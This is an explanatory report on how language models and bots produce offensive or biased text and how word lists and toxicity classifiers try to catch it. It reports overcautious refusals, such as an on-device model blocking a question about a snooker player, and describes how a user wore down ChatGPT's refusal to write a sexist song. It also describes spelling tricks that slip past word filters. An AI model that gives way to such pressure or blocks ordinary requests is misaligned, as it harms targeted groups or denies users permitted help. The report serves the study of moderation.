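Bui, Holtermann and colleagues found the same problem in German (*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, 2025). They paired 350 Wikipedia texts in seven German dialects with standard German versions and asked ten models which of the two writers certain adjectives described. A score of 1 means the model always matched the adjectives to writers according to the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means the reverse. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for the trait "uneducated". It scored 0.91 when recommending jobs, meaning it gave the dialect writer the job needing less education in more than 95% of cases. Larger models were again more biased than smaller ones from the same family.

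These scores look more alarming than they should because the models had to choose one writer or the other, and even a slight but consistent leaning produces a score near 1. But random errors inserted into standard German produced less bias than real dialect on almost every trait, so the models were reacting to more than unusual spelling.

Naming the dialect usually made the bias worse in the German study. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons, but naming the dialect reduced bias in two models when they rated tweets one at a time. These results only partly contradict the *Nature* study, although both teams present them as a contradiction. Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, a racial group, while the later prompts named a way of writing. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about race but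 not about dial ​ects.

The most recent model in these retests is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, gave it 15 pairs of sentences, each with one version in African American English and one in standard English, and asked it to pick three adjectives from a short list to describe each writer. It chose "lazy" 10 times for African American English and 3 times for standard English, and "intelligent" 7 times for African American English and 14 times for standard English. Phi-4 Mini, a Microsoft model, chose "intelligent" almost equally often for both, but still chose "lazy" 8 times for African American English and 3 times for standard English. Fifteen pairs is a very small sample, and some are not well matched. For example, one dialect version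 adds "as hell", which could affect the judgement by itself. The experiment suggests that the bias survived into 2025, but it cannot show how large the bias is, and none of these studies tested the largest models of late 2026.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment, the further training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, reduced open bias in Llama 3 70B but increased hidden bias. When asked whether it agreed that "black" goes with words for weapons, guilt or bad qualities, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before alignment and 8.1% after. When it had to distribute such words between "black" and "white" itself, the biased share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where chance would give 50%. In a smaller Llama model, the researchers found that alignment had made the model represent the two words as colours in such tasks. They suspect that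 its safety training takes effect only when it represents the words as races. When they inserted the internal signal for race, the biased share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The 91.4% may partly reflect the old symbolism of black as a sinister colour rather than a belief about people. The figure was only 38.5% when names typical of Black and white Americans replaced the colour words. The experiment is therefore better evidence that safety training depends on recognising a sensitive topic than that alignment makes models more racist. The dialect results fit the first interpretation, since a tweet about a bad dream does not look like a question about race.

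### How the associations reach an output

Chatbots seldom list adjectives about their users unprompted, so the stereotypes they have absorbed usually appear in less obvious ways. When asked to suggest occupations, the models Ullasci and colleagues tested more often named "construction worker" or "musician" for the dialect sentences and "teacher" or "journalist" for the standard ones. Bui and colleagues had models write short profiles of the two German writers. The models often made the standard German writers professors and researchers, while their profiles of dialect writers repeatedly mentioned the dialect itself. Models may also change how users express themselves. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models it tested favoured standard English continuations, even when the preceding text was in African American English. For example, after "But I ain't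 doing no dishes", most of them gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room".

None of these outputs is offensive by itself. "Construction worker" is a respectable suggestion, and the slight becomes visible only when someone compares it with the answer to the same message in standard English. Nobody intended the slight, and a filter that checks outputs one at a time before publication cannot detect it, however well it recognizes stereotypes. To find it, a developer has to audit the model by running matched messages through it and comparing the replies.

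Stereotypes are more likely to appear when models write jokes. In *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six open models the first halves of 10,000 jokes and asked for punchlines. One model completed a harmless set-up with a pun on "bar" that relied on the stereotype of the drunken Irishman. A classifier rated 55% of the completed jokes as stereotypical, and a language model used as a second judge rated 58% as stereotypical. When the prompt told the models to imitate a famous comedian, the classifier's figure rose to 59%.

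These rates don't represent ordinary requests, because the researchers took the neutral set-ups from jokes with stereotypical punchlines, which made the same kind of ending more likely. The toxicity ratings are also much less certain than the stereotype ratings, since the classifier labelled 71% of the jokes toxic and the language model only 35%.

Dogra and colleagues used a model trained on Reddit users' votes to score how funny each joke was, and stereotypical or toxic jokes scored 10 to 21% higher. A developer who generates several jokes and publishes the one with the best score would therefore unintentionally favour offensive ones. Human ratings of machine-written satire showed the same pattern, though less strongly. For some models, harmful punchlines were also more predictable than harmless ones, although the researchers had expected safety training to make them improbable. A detector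 for such jokes has to interpret the pun and recognise the stereotype, and the developer also has to check whether offensive jokes receive higher humour scores.

### Insults on request

Sometimes users intend the offence. They ask chatbots for euphemisms for hostile words, for ironic praise such as "how brave of him to attempt long division", or for jokes that let them deny being serious. They can also blame the chatbot for the wording.

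In *It Was Smart for an AI* (2023), Eve Gaumond and Benjamin Wittes describe getting ChatGPT to write a song that belittled women. At first it refused or wrote an encouraging song instead. After repeated requests, it produced verses that contained no slur but described a woman who works hard, never keeps up with the men and is ashamed of it. By the next morning, it was again giving such songs an uplifting ending. The episode is old by chatbot standards, but the weakness is general. Human feedback only makes such outputs improbable, so a determined user may still reach them.

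Wittes had earlier tried to get a chatbot to write an antisemitic poem, and it produced one about a banker with a big nose. The poem included both details without comment. Readers who know the antisemitic caricature will recognise it, while others will see only an odd poem about a banker. A detector would also have to recognise the caricature, and it would work much better with access to the user's request. The chatbot's operator has the whole conversation, which may make the user's aim plain, but a social network where the user later posts the poem has no access to that context.

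Gaumond also found an offensive output that seems to have resulted from caution. She asked for a story about a man who drove trains in Germany in 1942, and then asked who his passengers were. ChatGPT listed soldiers, supplies and civilians, and did not mention Jews even after further hints. Gaumond and Wittes blame the rules meant to prevent hateful content, and remark that a Holocaust denier might be proud of the result. Every sentence was polite, so a detector would need historical knowledge to detect the omission.

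### The question of intent

When nobody meant an insult, the offense can seem to come from the reader. A bot that swaps names has no opinion of transgender people, and Gaumond and Wittes stress that ChatGPT is not trying to offend anyone. Readers also disagree about what is offensive. The bot's Holocaust simile brought no complaints and started a lively conversation about books. Veale, who is Irish, was amused by a joke about the Irish famine but thinks it may anger other Irish people.

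Generative AI systems have no hostile intention, but this does not mean that each reader decides what their outputs mean. Grammar and common knowledge lead most people who read that Bruce Willis looked stunning in "her" dress to the same joke, whether or not anyone intended it. The argument that meaning depends on the reader is even weaker for absorbed stereotypes, because Hofmann and colleagues found the bias in the models' own probabilities, before any reader had interpreted an output.

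It has more force for the banker poem, where the offensive reading depends on a caricature that some readers have never met. Even there, the text should be judged by how its likely audience will understand it. A detector that looks for a wish to offend will miss most of the offensive text that bots and models produce by accident. Intent is more useful for deciding how to respond. An operator can suspend a user who keeps asking for disguised insults, but needs to change the program if the insult was accidental.

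Kazemi apologised for the bot's jokes, especially to transgender people, and did not use his lack of intent as an excuse. He wrote that he had long maintained that his bots should not say things he would not say himself. He had also long wanted a filter, and had started one but let it lapse. The first such headline was an accident, but once he knew that more would follow, leaving the code unchanged became a decision.

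## Word lists and matching rules

A word list is the simplest form of outer regulation. A program normalises a finished output by converting it to a standard form, such as all lower case. It then searches the text for each string on the list and blocks the output if it finds one. A list gives no score, so an operator who wants to catch more can't adjust a threshold and must instead add entries or change the rule for what counts as a match.

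The matching rule can matter as much as the list. Under whole-entry matching, the program blocks a text only if the entire text is identical to an entry. Under whole-word matching, it looks for the entry as a separate word, and under substring matching it looks for the same letters anywhere, even inside a longer word. Suppose the list contains only "hell" and the program ignores capitals and punctuation:

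| Text | Whole-entry matching | Whole-word matching | Substring matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hell!" | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| "Go to hell" | passed | blocked | blocked |
| "You hellhound" | passed | passed | blocked |
| "Good morning, Michelle" | passed | passed | blocked |

### WordFilter

Darius Kazemi, who made @twoheadlines, used to copy a file of forbidden words from one bot to the next. In 2013 he published it as WordFilter, a small package that other bot-makers can install. *New npm package for bot-makers* (Kazemi, 2013) says the list contains words he would not say himself, mainly "words of oppression", meaning racist, sexist and ableist terms. He leaves out scatological swear words because he has no objection to them.

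Veale puts Kazemi's list at ten times the length of George Carlin's 1972 list of seven words nobody can say on television. It includes "idiot", "crazy" and "lunatic", which can imply mental deficiency. Kazemi wanted to stop his bots from producing hate speech by accident, not to keep them polite, so the filter blocks "crazy" but allows common swear words.

The developer dariusk chose substring matching for *wordfilter* because people keep coining insults by joining an old one to another word, and he could not keep up with the compounds. In its documentation, he writes that he is willing to block "homogenous" and "Pakistan", which both begin with the letters of a derogatory term, in order to miss fewer insults. Veale adds "homology", a term from biology, and "Scunthorpe", an English town whose name contains a coarse word. Programmers call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

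Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) object in *Let's Talk About Race* that Pakistan is an entire country, and that blocking its name makes the country and its diaspora invisible. The objection is serious for a chatbot, whose users may well want to talk about Pakistan. It matters less for a bot that nobody relies on for information, but even there the blocklist entry removes mentions of the people it was meant to protect.

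WordFilter also misses some overt offence. Veale points out that it passes sentences of the form "all [ethnicity] are [vulgarity]", because the list contains neither the ordinary names of groups nor ordinary vulgarities. Adding the names would prevent Kazemi's bots from ever mentioning those groups, and adding the vulgarities would block harmless swearing that he wants to allow.

A rule that combines several lists can do better. A University of Sheffield abuse detector for tweets combines separate lists of slurs, offensive words and sensitive markers in rules that decide whether a tweet is abusive and whether the abuse targets the recipient. A similar rule could block the name of a group followed by "are" and a vulgar noun. But it would still pass "Never trust a Belgian", and it would block text that quotes the insult to condemn it.

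### Words with innocent uses

Carlin noticed that many milder terms, such as "prick", were "two-way" words with both a vulgar and an innocent use. One Foot Tsunami's *That Profanity Filter Stinks* (2020) describes a palaeontology conference whose software blocked "bone", "pubic" and "stream". One participant complained that people in the field regularly find pubic bones in streams. The software also blocked "Wang" but not "Johnson". Both are common surnames and slang for the penis, so the blog calls the difference racist.

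Exceptions can fix some of these errors. In *deep profanity filter*, a package for programmers, an operator can exempt a pattern such as "\*sword\*", where the asterisks stand for any other letters, so that a ban on a shorter string does not block words that match the pattern. An exception for "Scunthorpe" works because the town's name is never an insult. An exception cannot separate the offensive and inoffensive uses of "bone", because both have the same spelling. Some slurs also have both kinds of use because members of the targeted group have reclaimed them, and trained classifiers have trouble with these too.

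### Disguised spellings

People who know which words a filter blocks can change the spelling, as spammers do with "v1agra". Developers respond with more thorough normalisation. The package *badwords-filter* detects digits that stand for letters, accented characters, and extra or missing repeated letters. If the list contains "idiot" and someone writes "1DÍOOOT", the program can convert the text to lower case ("1díooot"), replace the digit ("idíooot"), remove the accent ("idiooot") and reduce the repeated letters to one, which produces the listed word "idiot".

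Normalizing text before matching can create false positives. If the program reduces repeated letters in the text, it must do the same to the list, or entries with double letters will never match. "Hell" then becomes "hel", and substring matching blocks "help". Removing apostrophes turns "he'll" into "hell", which even whole-word matching would block.

Normalisation matters most where users supply the text or ask a chatbot to disguise a word. A bot that draws on newspapers or books will rarely produce a spelling like "1díooot" by itself.

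### Lists graded by region and severity

WordFilter treats "crazy" and the worst racial slur alike, but other sources grade their words. HateBase, an online database retired in 2022, indexed terms by severity and by where people use them. The British media regulator Ofcom commissions surveys of what language the public finds acceptable on television and radio at different times of day. Its reports separate general swear words from discriminatory language and identify new discriminatory terms.

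Veale suggests drawing on both for bots' word lists, so that a bot can use a word in one region and avoid it in another. An operator could also block only severe terms in a service for adults, but block mild ones too in a service for children. Veale warns that the grades are subjective. HateBase, for example, rated a slur for Germans as highly as the word "Nazi". Each grade also applies to a word in all its uses, so the grades do not solve the problem with "bone".

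A list works only in the languages it covers. In *Poem Bot*, Howard describes a bot that posted extracts from published poems, one of which contained an old racial slur. Howard wrote a list to screen the poems but knew only English slurs, so restricted the bot to English. Ready-made lists can fill some gaps. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports moderators of independent social networks, points them to Kazemi's list, one from the social network Bluesky, Ofcom's guide, and a list from the picture agency Shutterstock that covers more than 25 languages.

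### Coca-Cola's campaigns

In 2015 Coca-Cola ran a Twitter campaign called #MakeItHappy. When someone replied to an unpleasant tweet with the hashtag, the company's account reposted the tweet's text as a cheerful picture made of typed characters. Caity Weaver, a writer at the website Gawker, tried this with a white nationalist slogan, and the account posted it in the shape of a balloon dog. Her colleague Adam Pash then built a bot that got the account to repeat the opening of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* line by line. Coca-Cola ended the promotion and deleted the tweets, as the writers' editor, Max Read, recalls in his newsletter, Read Max.

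An ordinary word list might not have prevented this, because the slogan consists of everyday words and *Mein Kampf* begins with an account of Hitler's birthplace. Coca-Cola could have listed the slogan as a phrase, but not every text that someone might send.

The company used a much longer list in 2016, when it let people add their own words to short animations. Ian Bogost, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran an English dictionary through the app and noted which words it refused. RNZ's *Culture jamming, celebrity, and artistic expression* (2016) reports over 3,000 banned words. Veale lists "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco" among them, and explains that few of the words were offensive alone but many could form part of a racist insult or an attack on the company.

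When the app refused a user's text, it deleted the text without giving a reason and reported that "something went wrong", according to MediaPost's *Wacky Rules For Coca-Cola Ads*. Yet Digiday's *Coca-Cola's GIF maker is getting trolled on Tumblr* found animations with the words "diarrhea", "divorce" and "Benghazi". Operators usually keep their lists secret so that people cannot write around them, but Bogost's test shows that users can work out the list if an app answers every attempt. A dictionary test misses any blocked phrases, names or slang that are not in the dictionary, so the real list may have been longer than the test showed.

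Coca-Cola's personalised bottles had similar gaps. Later in 2015, Read could not order one for "Hitler" or "Osama", but he received bottles for "Himmler", "Goering" and "Usama". "Usama" and "Osama" are spellings of the same Arabic name, but replacing digits or accents would not have connected them. By 2021 customers could write labels of up to 36 characters. The tool rejected "Hitler" but accepted "I am Hitler". Techdirt's *Coca Cola Realizes Custom Bottle Labels Involve Moderation Issues* infers from this that the tool compared whole entries. Whole-word matching would have caught "I am Hitler", but not "forced labor", which the tool accepted when The Daily Dot tried it, although it rejected "slavery". Coca-Cola said that the web tool was only the first check before production.

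### The *Hamlet* remark and the limits of a longer list

The phrase "only became as emotional as a woman" contains no word that belongs on a list and no disguised spelling to undo. Adding longer entries to the list does not help much. A short piece of the phrase, such as "as a woman", also occurs in many harmless sentences, which the list would then block. The full sentence occurs almost nowhere else, so listing it would block the remark only after somebody had already noticed it.

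A medium-length phrase works better as a list entry. "Emotional as a woman" is usually insulting, and listing it would have stopped this post. But a bot that collects similes from the web could find "weepy as a girl" next. With 50 unflattering adjectives and 20 words for women, the operator would need to list 1,000 phrases to cover one prejudice in one construction.

A matching rule could replace those phrases with the pattern "as [adjective] as a [word for a woman]". The rule would block "as brave as a woman who has raised five children". The operator could prevent this by restricting the rule to unkind adjectives, but "emotional" is only sometimes unkind. The rule would also miss "*Hamlet* brought out the woman in me", which can express the same prejudice without a simile. To tell these sentences apart, a detector has to work out what each one implies about women, which string matching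 does not do.

### Who can afford to block too much

Even so, lists have advantages. They need no training data and very little computing power, and a developer can correct an omission in seconds. Parker Higgins, a bot-maker quoted in Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*, said it was easy to stop a bot from using slurs: "You just add one more line." Lists are also predictable, since the same text always gets the same result. Veale complains that platforms with list-based filters often cannot give a compelling reason for censoring a particular text. That is fair, but a program can at least report which entry matched, if the operator is willing to reveal it.

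Lists also catch a good deal of overt offence. Wiegand and colleagues' lexicon matched roughly a third to three quarters of abusive posts, depending on the dataset. People wrote those posts, and the share may differ for bots. Veale concludes that every system that generates new text should run with a list, especially one that learns from its users, as Tay did.

Bots still get past their word lists by chance. Boing Boing (2016) quotes Rob Dubbin, who made the Twitter bot Olivia Taters, as saying that he would install a filter and the bot would then produce something that got around it, "not on purpose". He deleted offensive tweets by hand, which was possible only because the bot posted slowly.

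How much false positives matter depends on who runs the filter. Suppose a list blocks 1% of harmless texts. A bot that posts ten times a day loses a harmless post about every ten days and can immediately write another. A social network with ten million harmless posts a day would block 100,000 of them, each by someone who meant to say that particular thing. A chatbot is somewhere in between. It can reword many answers to get past the filter, but some need a blocked word, as directions to Scunthorpe need the town's name.

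Veale's bot @BotOnBotAction described Twitter users in invented colours. One tweet included "redneck-red", "ass-brown" and "Lebowski-weed-green", and Twitter suspended the bot for hateful conduct. In its notice, Twitter listed every ground in the policy, from race to serious disease, without specifying which applied. Many tweets with the same words stayed up. Twitter did not disclose whether a word list was responsible, but the case shows how little an author can learn from a sanction when the problem is a few words with both offensive and harmless uses.

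### Lists in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use word lists alongside language models. Amazon Bedrock, a service for building applications on such models, can check both prompts and responses for exact words and phrases, according to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. Amazon maintains a profanity list, and customers can add up to 10,000 items of their own, including competitors' names as well as insults, according to AWS's *GuardrailWordPolicy* (2026). Bedrock matches whole words, so "competitor" misses "competitors", according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*. Kazemi chose to match parts of words instead. Whole-word matching suits a commercial chatbot because it can block a slur without blocking "Pakistan", but it misses any compound the customer has not listed.

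Some products edit the output instead of blocking it. The filter described in TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* replaces a listed word with "[FILTERED]" by default. This hides a slur, but "All Belgians are [FILTERED]" is still plainly an insult.

China's official safety standard for generative AI services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The library should have at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, which range from subversion to obscenity. It should also have at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or age, so discrimination may account for as few as 900 entries.

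The standard also requires providers to use "technologies such as keyword libraries" to review the outputs of models that run on a user's own device. A keyword list suits this because it is small and works offline. The standard also includes keywords among its methods for filtering training data, as a form of inner regulation.

Newer systems can make errors that look like a word list's, even when outsiders don't know the cause. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer testing Apple's iOS 27 reports that the built-in language model refused the request "Tell me about Judd Trump". Judd Trump is a professional snooker player. A more permissive setting fixed the problem for plain text but not for the structured answers the app needed. The refusal could have come from a keyword match or a classifier that had learned to treat the surname as sensitive.

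## Trained toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can flag insults missing from a word list. It also processes each word along with the surrounding words, which in principle lets it distinguish a palaeontologist's use of "bone" from the vulgar one.

### From labelled comments to a score

Developers first collect a large number of comments and ask people to label each one as toxic or harmless. They then take an encoder, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language and that turns any comment into a list of numbers. Comments with similar wording or meaning get similar lists. A final layer multiplies each number in the list, h, by a weight, w, and adds up the results together with a constant, b. The logistic function converts the total, z, into a score between 0 and 1:

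z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a simplified encoder turns "You are an idiot" into three numbers, 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 (a real encoder produces hundreds per comment). If the weights are 1.2, −0.6 and 0.4 and the constant is −1.0, then z = 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, and the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.2)), or about 0.90. An operator with a threshold of 0.8 would block this output.

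During training, a program computes a penalty for each score, which is −ln(score) if annotators labeled the comment toxic and −ln(1 − score) if they labeled it harmless. A score of 0.90 gets a penalty of 0.11 if the label is toxic and 2.30 if it is harmless. The program then changes the weights, and usually the encoder too, in small steps that reduce the average penalty.

This kind of training teaches the classifier to use anything that predicts the labels. If a word appears mostly in toxic comments, raising the score of every comment that contains it will lower the average penalty, even if the word is not an insult. Subtle offence can instead receive too low a score. If the encoder turned the *Hamlet* remark into 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, z would be −1.16 and the score only 0.24. For a higher score, the encoder would have to represent what the simile implies about women, and it has few labelled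 comments to learn that from.

### Perspective API

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. A developer sends it a text and receives a score, such as the 0.9 in the example in Google's *Get started with Perspective API*. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied it. The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind and offers no direct help with moving to another.

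Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave a discussion. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the annotators used a looser rule and could label a comment toxic for its rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone. Both definitions suit a comment section better than a chatbot. The *Hamlet* remark has a sexist premise, but it is polite in tone and no Twitter user objected to it, so a low score would arguably be correct by Perspective's definition.

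Perspective scores every text in isolation, so "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today" gets the same score whether it is a compliment or a taunt. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its documentation does not mention. Many chatbot answers are longer than that, which is fewer than 100 words. An operator would have to split a long answer into pieces and score each one to catch an insult in the last paragraph.

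The scores are not calibrated probabilities. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, so for a chatbot that rarely produces toxic text, far fewer than 80% of the outputs that score 0.8 will be toxic. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) points out that the scores also do not measure severity. A remark that every reader finds slightly rude can score higher than a vicious one that many readers would not recognise as toxic.

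Perspective's scores had no fixed meaning, so users had to choose their own threshold for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 in *RealToxicityPrompts*, other researchers used 0.7, and the comment software that Coral makes for news organisations had a default of 0.8. A text that scored 0.75 would count as toxic under the researchers' thresholds but not under Coral's default.

### Scores that changed without notice

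Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change, but it did not number the versions and announced only some of the updates. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring the *RealToxicityPrompts* dataset in February 2023, using the same texts as in 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

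Such a shift can change conclusions about language models. HELM, a public benchmark, added models over several months and kept each model's original toxicity score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of all 37 models, the share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which altered 24 places in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd on the same outputs. The 2020 toxicity figures for GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 also came out lower with the newer version of Perspective, so the original figures are not directly comparable with later results.

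Researchers could avoid the problem by rescoring old outputs whenever they compared them with new ones, but they won't be able to after the closure. Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but the scores don't cover new text, such as a sentence that a chatbot writes in 2027.

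### The gap between overt and subtle offence

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, compared how classifiers handled overt and subtle offence. For overt offence they used tweets that other researchers had collected using offensive keywords. For subtle offence they used two existing datasets. Latent Hatred, by ElSherief and colleagues, contains implicit hate speech from hate groups on Twitter. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups that GPT-3 generated from a few examples. According to *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), more than 98% of ToxiGen's toxic statements are implicit. One of these toxic statements makes a woman's goodness depend on how much of her skin she covers.

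Wen and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 for implicitly toxic replies to provocative messages from BAD, a set of nearly 6,000 conversations in which people tried to get chatbots to say something toxic. The table gives the share of toxic texts that each classifier labelled harmless. The researchers trained the classifiers in the last two columns themselves.

| Test set | Perspective | OpenAI's moderation tool | Classifier trained on ToxiGen | Classifier trained on BAD |
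|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive tweets | 14.1% | 73.2% | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| ToxiGen | 72.3% | 67.9% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Latent Hatred | 72.9% | 74.6% | 42.1% | 16.1% |
| GPT-3.5 replies | 96.7% | 96.7% | 75.1% | 64.1% |

GPT-3.5 did not always produce what it was asked for, so three annotators, all university students of English, labelled each reply as toxic or non-toxic, with moderate to substantial agreement. They judged 57% of the replies toxic, and the last row counts only those. The test used 311 messages, so the percentages in that row are based on roughly 180 replies. Perspective gave a score of only 3% to a reply in which GPT-3.5 defended child labour in the Industrial Revolution by saying that the children learned useful skills.

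The 97% figure comes from a 2023 stress test of replies that a now outdated model wrote on request, and the rate for ordinary chatbot answers could be very different. Perspective's results on the tweets and on Latent Hatred are stronger evidence of a gap, because people wrote both sets and were not trying to evade a particular classifier. The table omits false positive rates, and the classifier trained on BAD may owe part of its success to flagging many harmless texts too.

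OpenAI's tool missed 73% of even the openly offensive tweets, most likely because it did not measure rudeness. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's categories. A text counted as hateful only if it attacked a group, or attacked people because they belonged to one. Other categories covered violence, self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI had not yet released the harassment category it was developing, so a tweet that swore at someone or called them an idiot fitted none of the available categories. The tool may have changed before Wen and colleagues tested it, but their result is still a reason not to assume that all moderation scores measure the same thing.

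Hate speech classifiers can have the reverse problem and flag texts that are merely rude. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested automatic detection on tweets in several languages and found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. Most of the false positives were profane or aggressive tweets that did not target a protected group. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were of this kind. GPT-5.1, a far larger model, reached high recall only with very low precision.

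### A later audit of commercial services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 and reported both false alarms and misses. The table compares ToxiGen with Civil Comments, a set of long, human-written comments whose toxicity is mostly explicit. Half the texts in each set were harmless.

| Service | Civil Comments: missed | Civil Comments: false positive rate | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: false positive rate |
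|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 20.9% | 3.3% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.1% | 20.4% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% |

OpenAI's miss rate of 33.2% is doubtful. On a balanced test set, it would imply an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%, which fits a miss rate of about 54%. Google's miss rate of 1.8% is little evidence of accuracy, since the service also flagged more than half of the harmless comments.

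Perspective again missed about three quarters of the toxic statements in ToxiGen, which are machine-written, but it hardly ever flagged a harmless one. Given one toxic and one harmless statement picked at random from ToxiGen, it would score the toxic one higher 83% of the time. Its scores therefore contained a good deal of information about subtle offence that was lost at the threshold used. A lower threshold would recover some of it but cause more false alarms. Perspective also missed 55% of the toxic posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of human-written posts that contain stereotypes and other implicit hate speech.

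To find out which words caused the services' errors, the researchers hid words in the misclassified texts and measured how the scores changed. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful texts, which helps explain why classifiers miss stereotypes such as "Women love talking about their feelings".

### Retraining on the missed examples

A classifier learns from its examples, so the obvious way to improve it is to give it better ones. Wen and colleagues added 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies to the BAD conversations. Half came from GPT-3.5 and half from LLaMA-13B, a smaller model they had tuned to write replies that were harder to detect. They then measured recall on new replies.

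| Training data | Recall on BAD | Recall on GPT-3.5 replies | Recall on LLaMA replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAD only | 75% | 36% | 10% |
| BAD and GPT-3.5 replies | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| BAD and both kinds of reply | 78% | 82% | 79% |

Adding GPT-3.5 examples to the training data raised the share of LLaMA replies the classifier caught from 10% to 72% (middle row). The training data contained no LLaMA replies, so the classifier had evidently learned something more general than the phrases one model uses often.

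But the new replies were still close to the training data. The LLaMA model had first learned to write such replies by training on GPT-3.5's, and both models were responding to the same kind of provocation. Wen and colleagues did not test the repaired classifier on ToxiGen or Latent Hatred. They also reported only recall, which does not measure false positives. After training on thousands of toxic examples in a chatbot's smooth style, a classifier may start to flag the style itself, and only a test on harmless chatbot answers would reveal that.

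### Identity terms, dialect and reclaimed words

Jigsaw's own researchers reported that an early version of Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Training data can easily cause this error. *Lost in Moderation* found that in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, 85% of the sentences with a neutral word for a marginalised group were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on such data can predict most of these labels from the group's name alone.

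The audit tested for this by changing only the group named in a sentence, for example from a majority group to a minority. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. With that increase, a harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.5 would score 0.74 and cross a threshold of 0.7. Google's service produced the most extreme result, flagging 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, although 200 of the 400 were harmless.

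Perspective and several academic classifiers also flagged African American English more often than other text. This adds to the hidden prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured in language models. A chatbot that replies in a user's own dialect may have more of its answers blocked, even if nothing in them is offensive. Outsiders could measure this disparity in Perspective but not trace its cause, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the data or what instructions the labellers followed.

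A classifier's accuracy can also vary by language. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites research in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Perspective missed this overt insult even though it officially supported Hindi.

These errors can also spread into the models whose outputs Perspective checks. Google and DeepMind, among others, have used Perspective to remove toxic pages from training text, a form of inner regulation. This filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African American English and of writing by and about gay and transgender people, so a model has less chance to learn from either. Developers who then use Perspective to grade the finished model will not be able to detect this loss from its scores.

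Reclaimed slurs are harder to handle because whether they are acceptable depends on who uses them. Two of the auditors read a sample of OpenAI's false alarms and attributed 10% to reclaimed language and another 6% to counter-speech, which challenges hateful statements and often repeats their words. Blocking a person's use of a reclaimed word is a form of censorship. A chatbot belongs to no group that could reclaim a slur, so an operator has good reason to stop it from using one unprompted. The chatbot still needs some of these words to answer questions. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks "What is queer theory?" and gets no answer because of the filter.

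### Remedies for false alarms

OpenAI found that an early version of its moderation tool classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. In response, Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial training sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". They labeled a sentence hateful if its subject was a group of people and harmless if it was an object, such as a black blanket. Other training sentences mention groups neutrally, so the classifier has to learn the combination of group and unkind adjective rather than rely on either alone. The area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content, which measures precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

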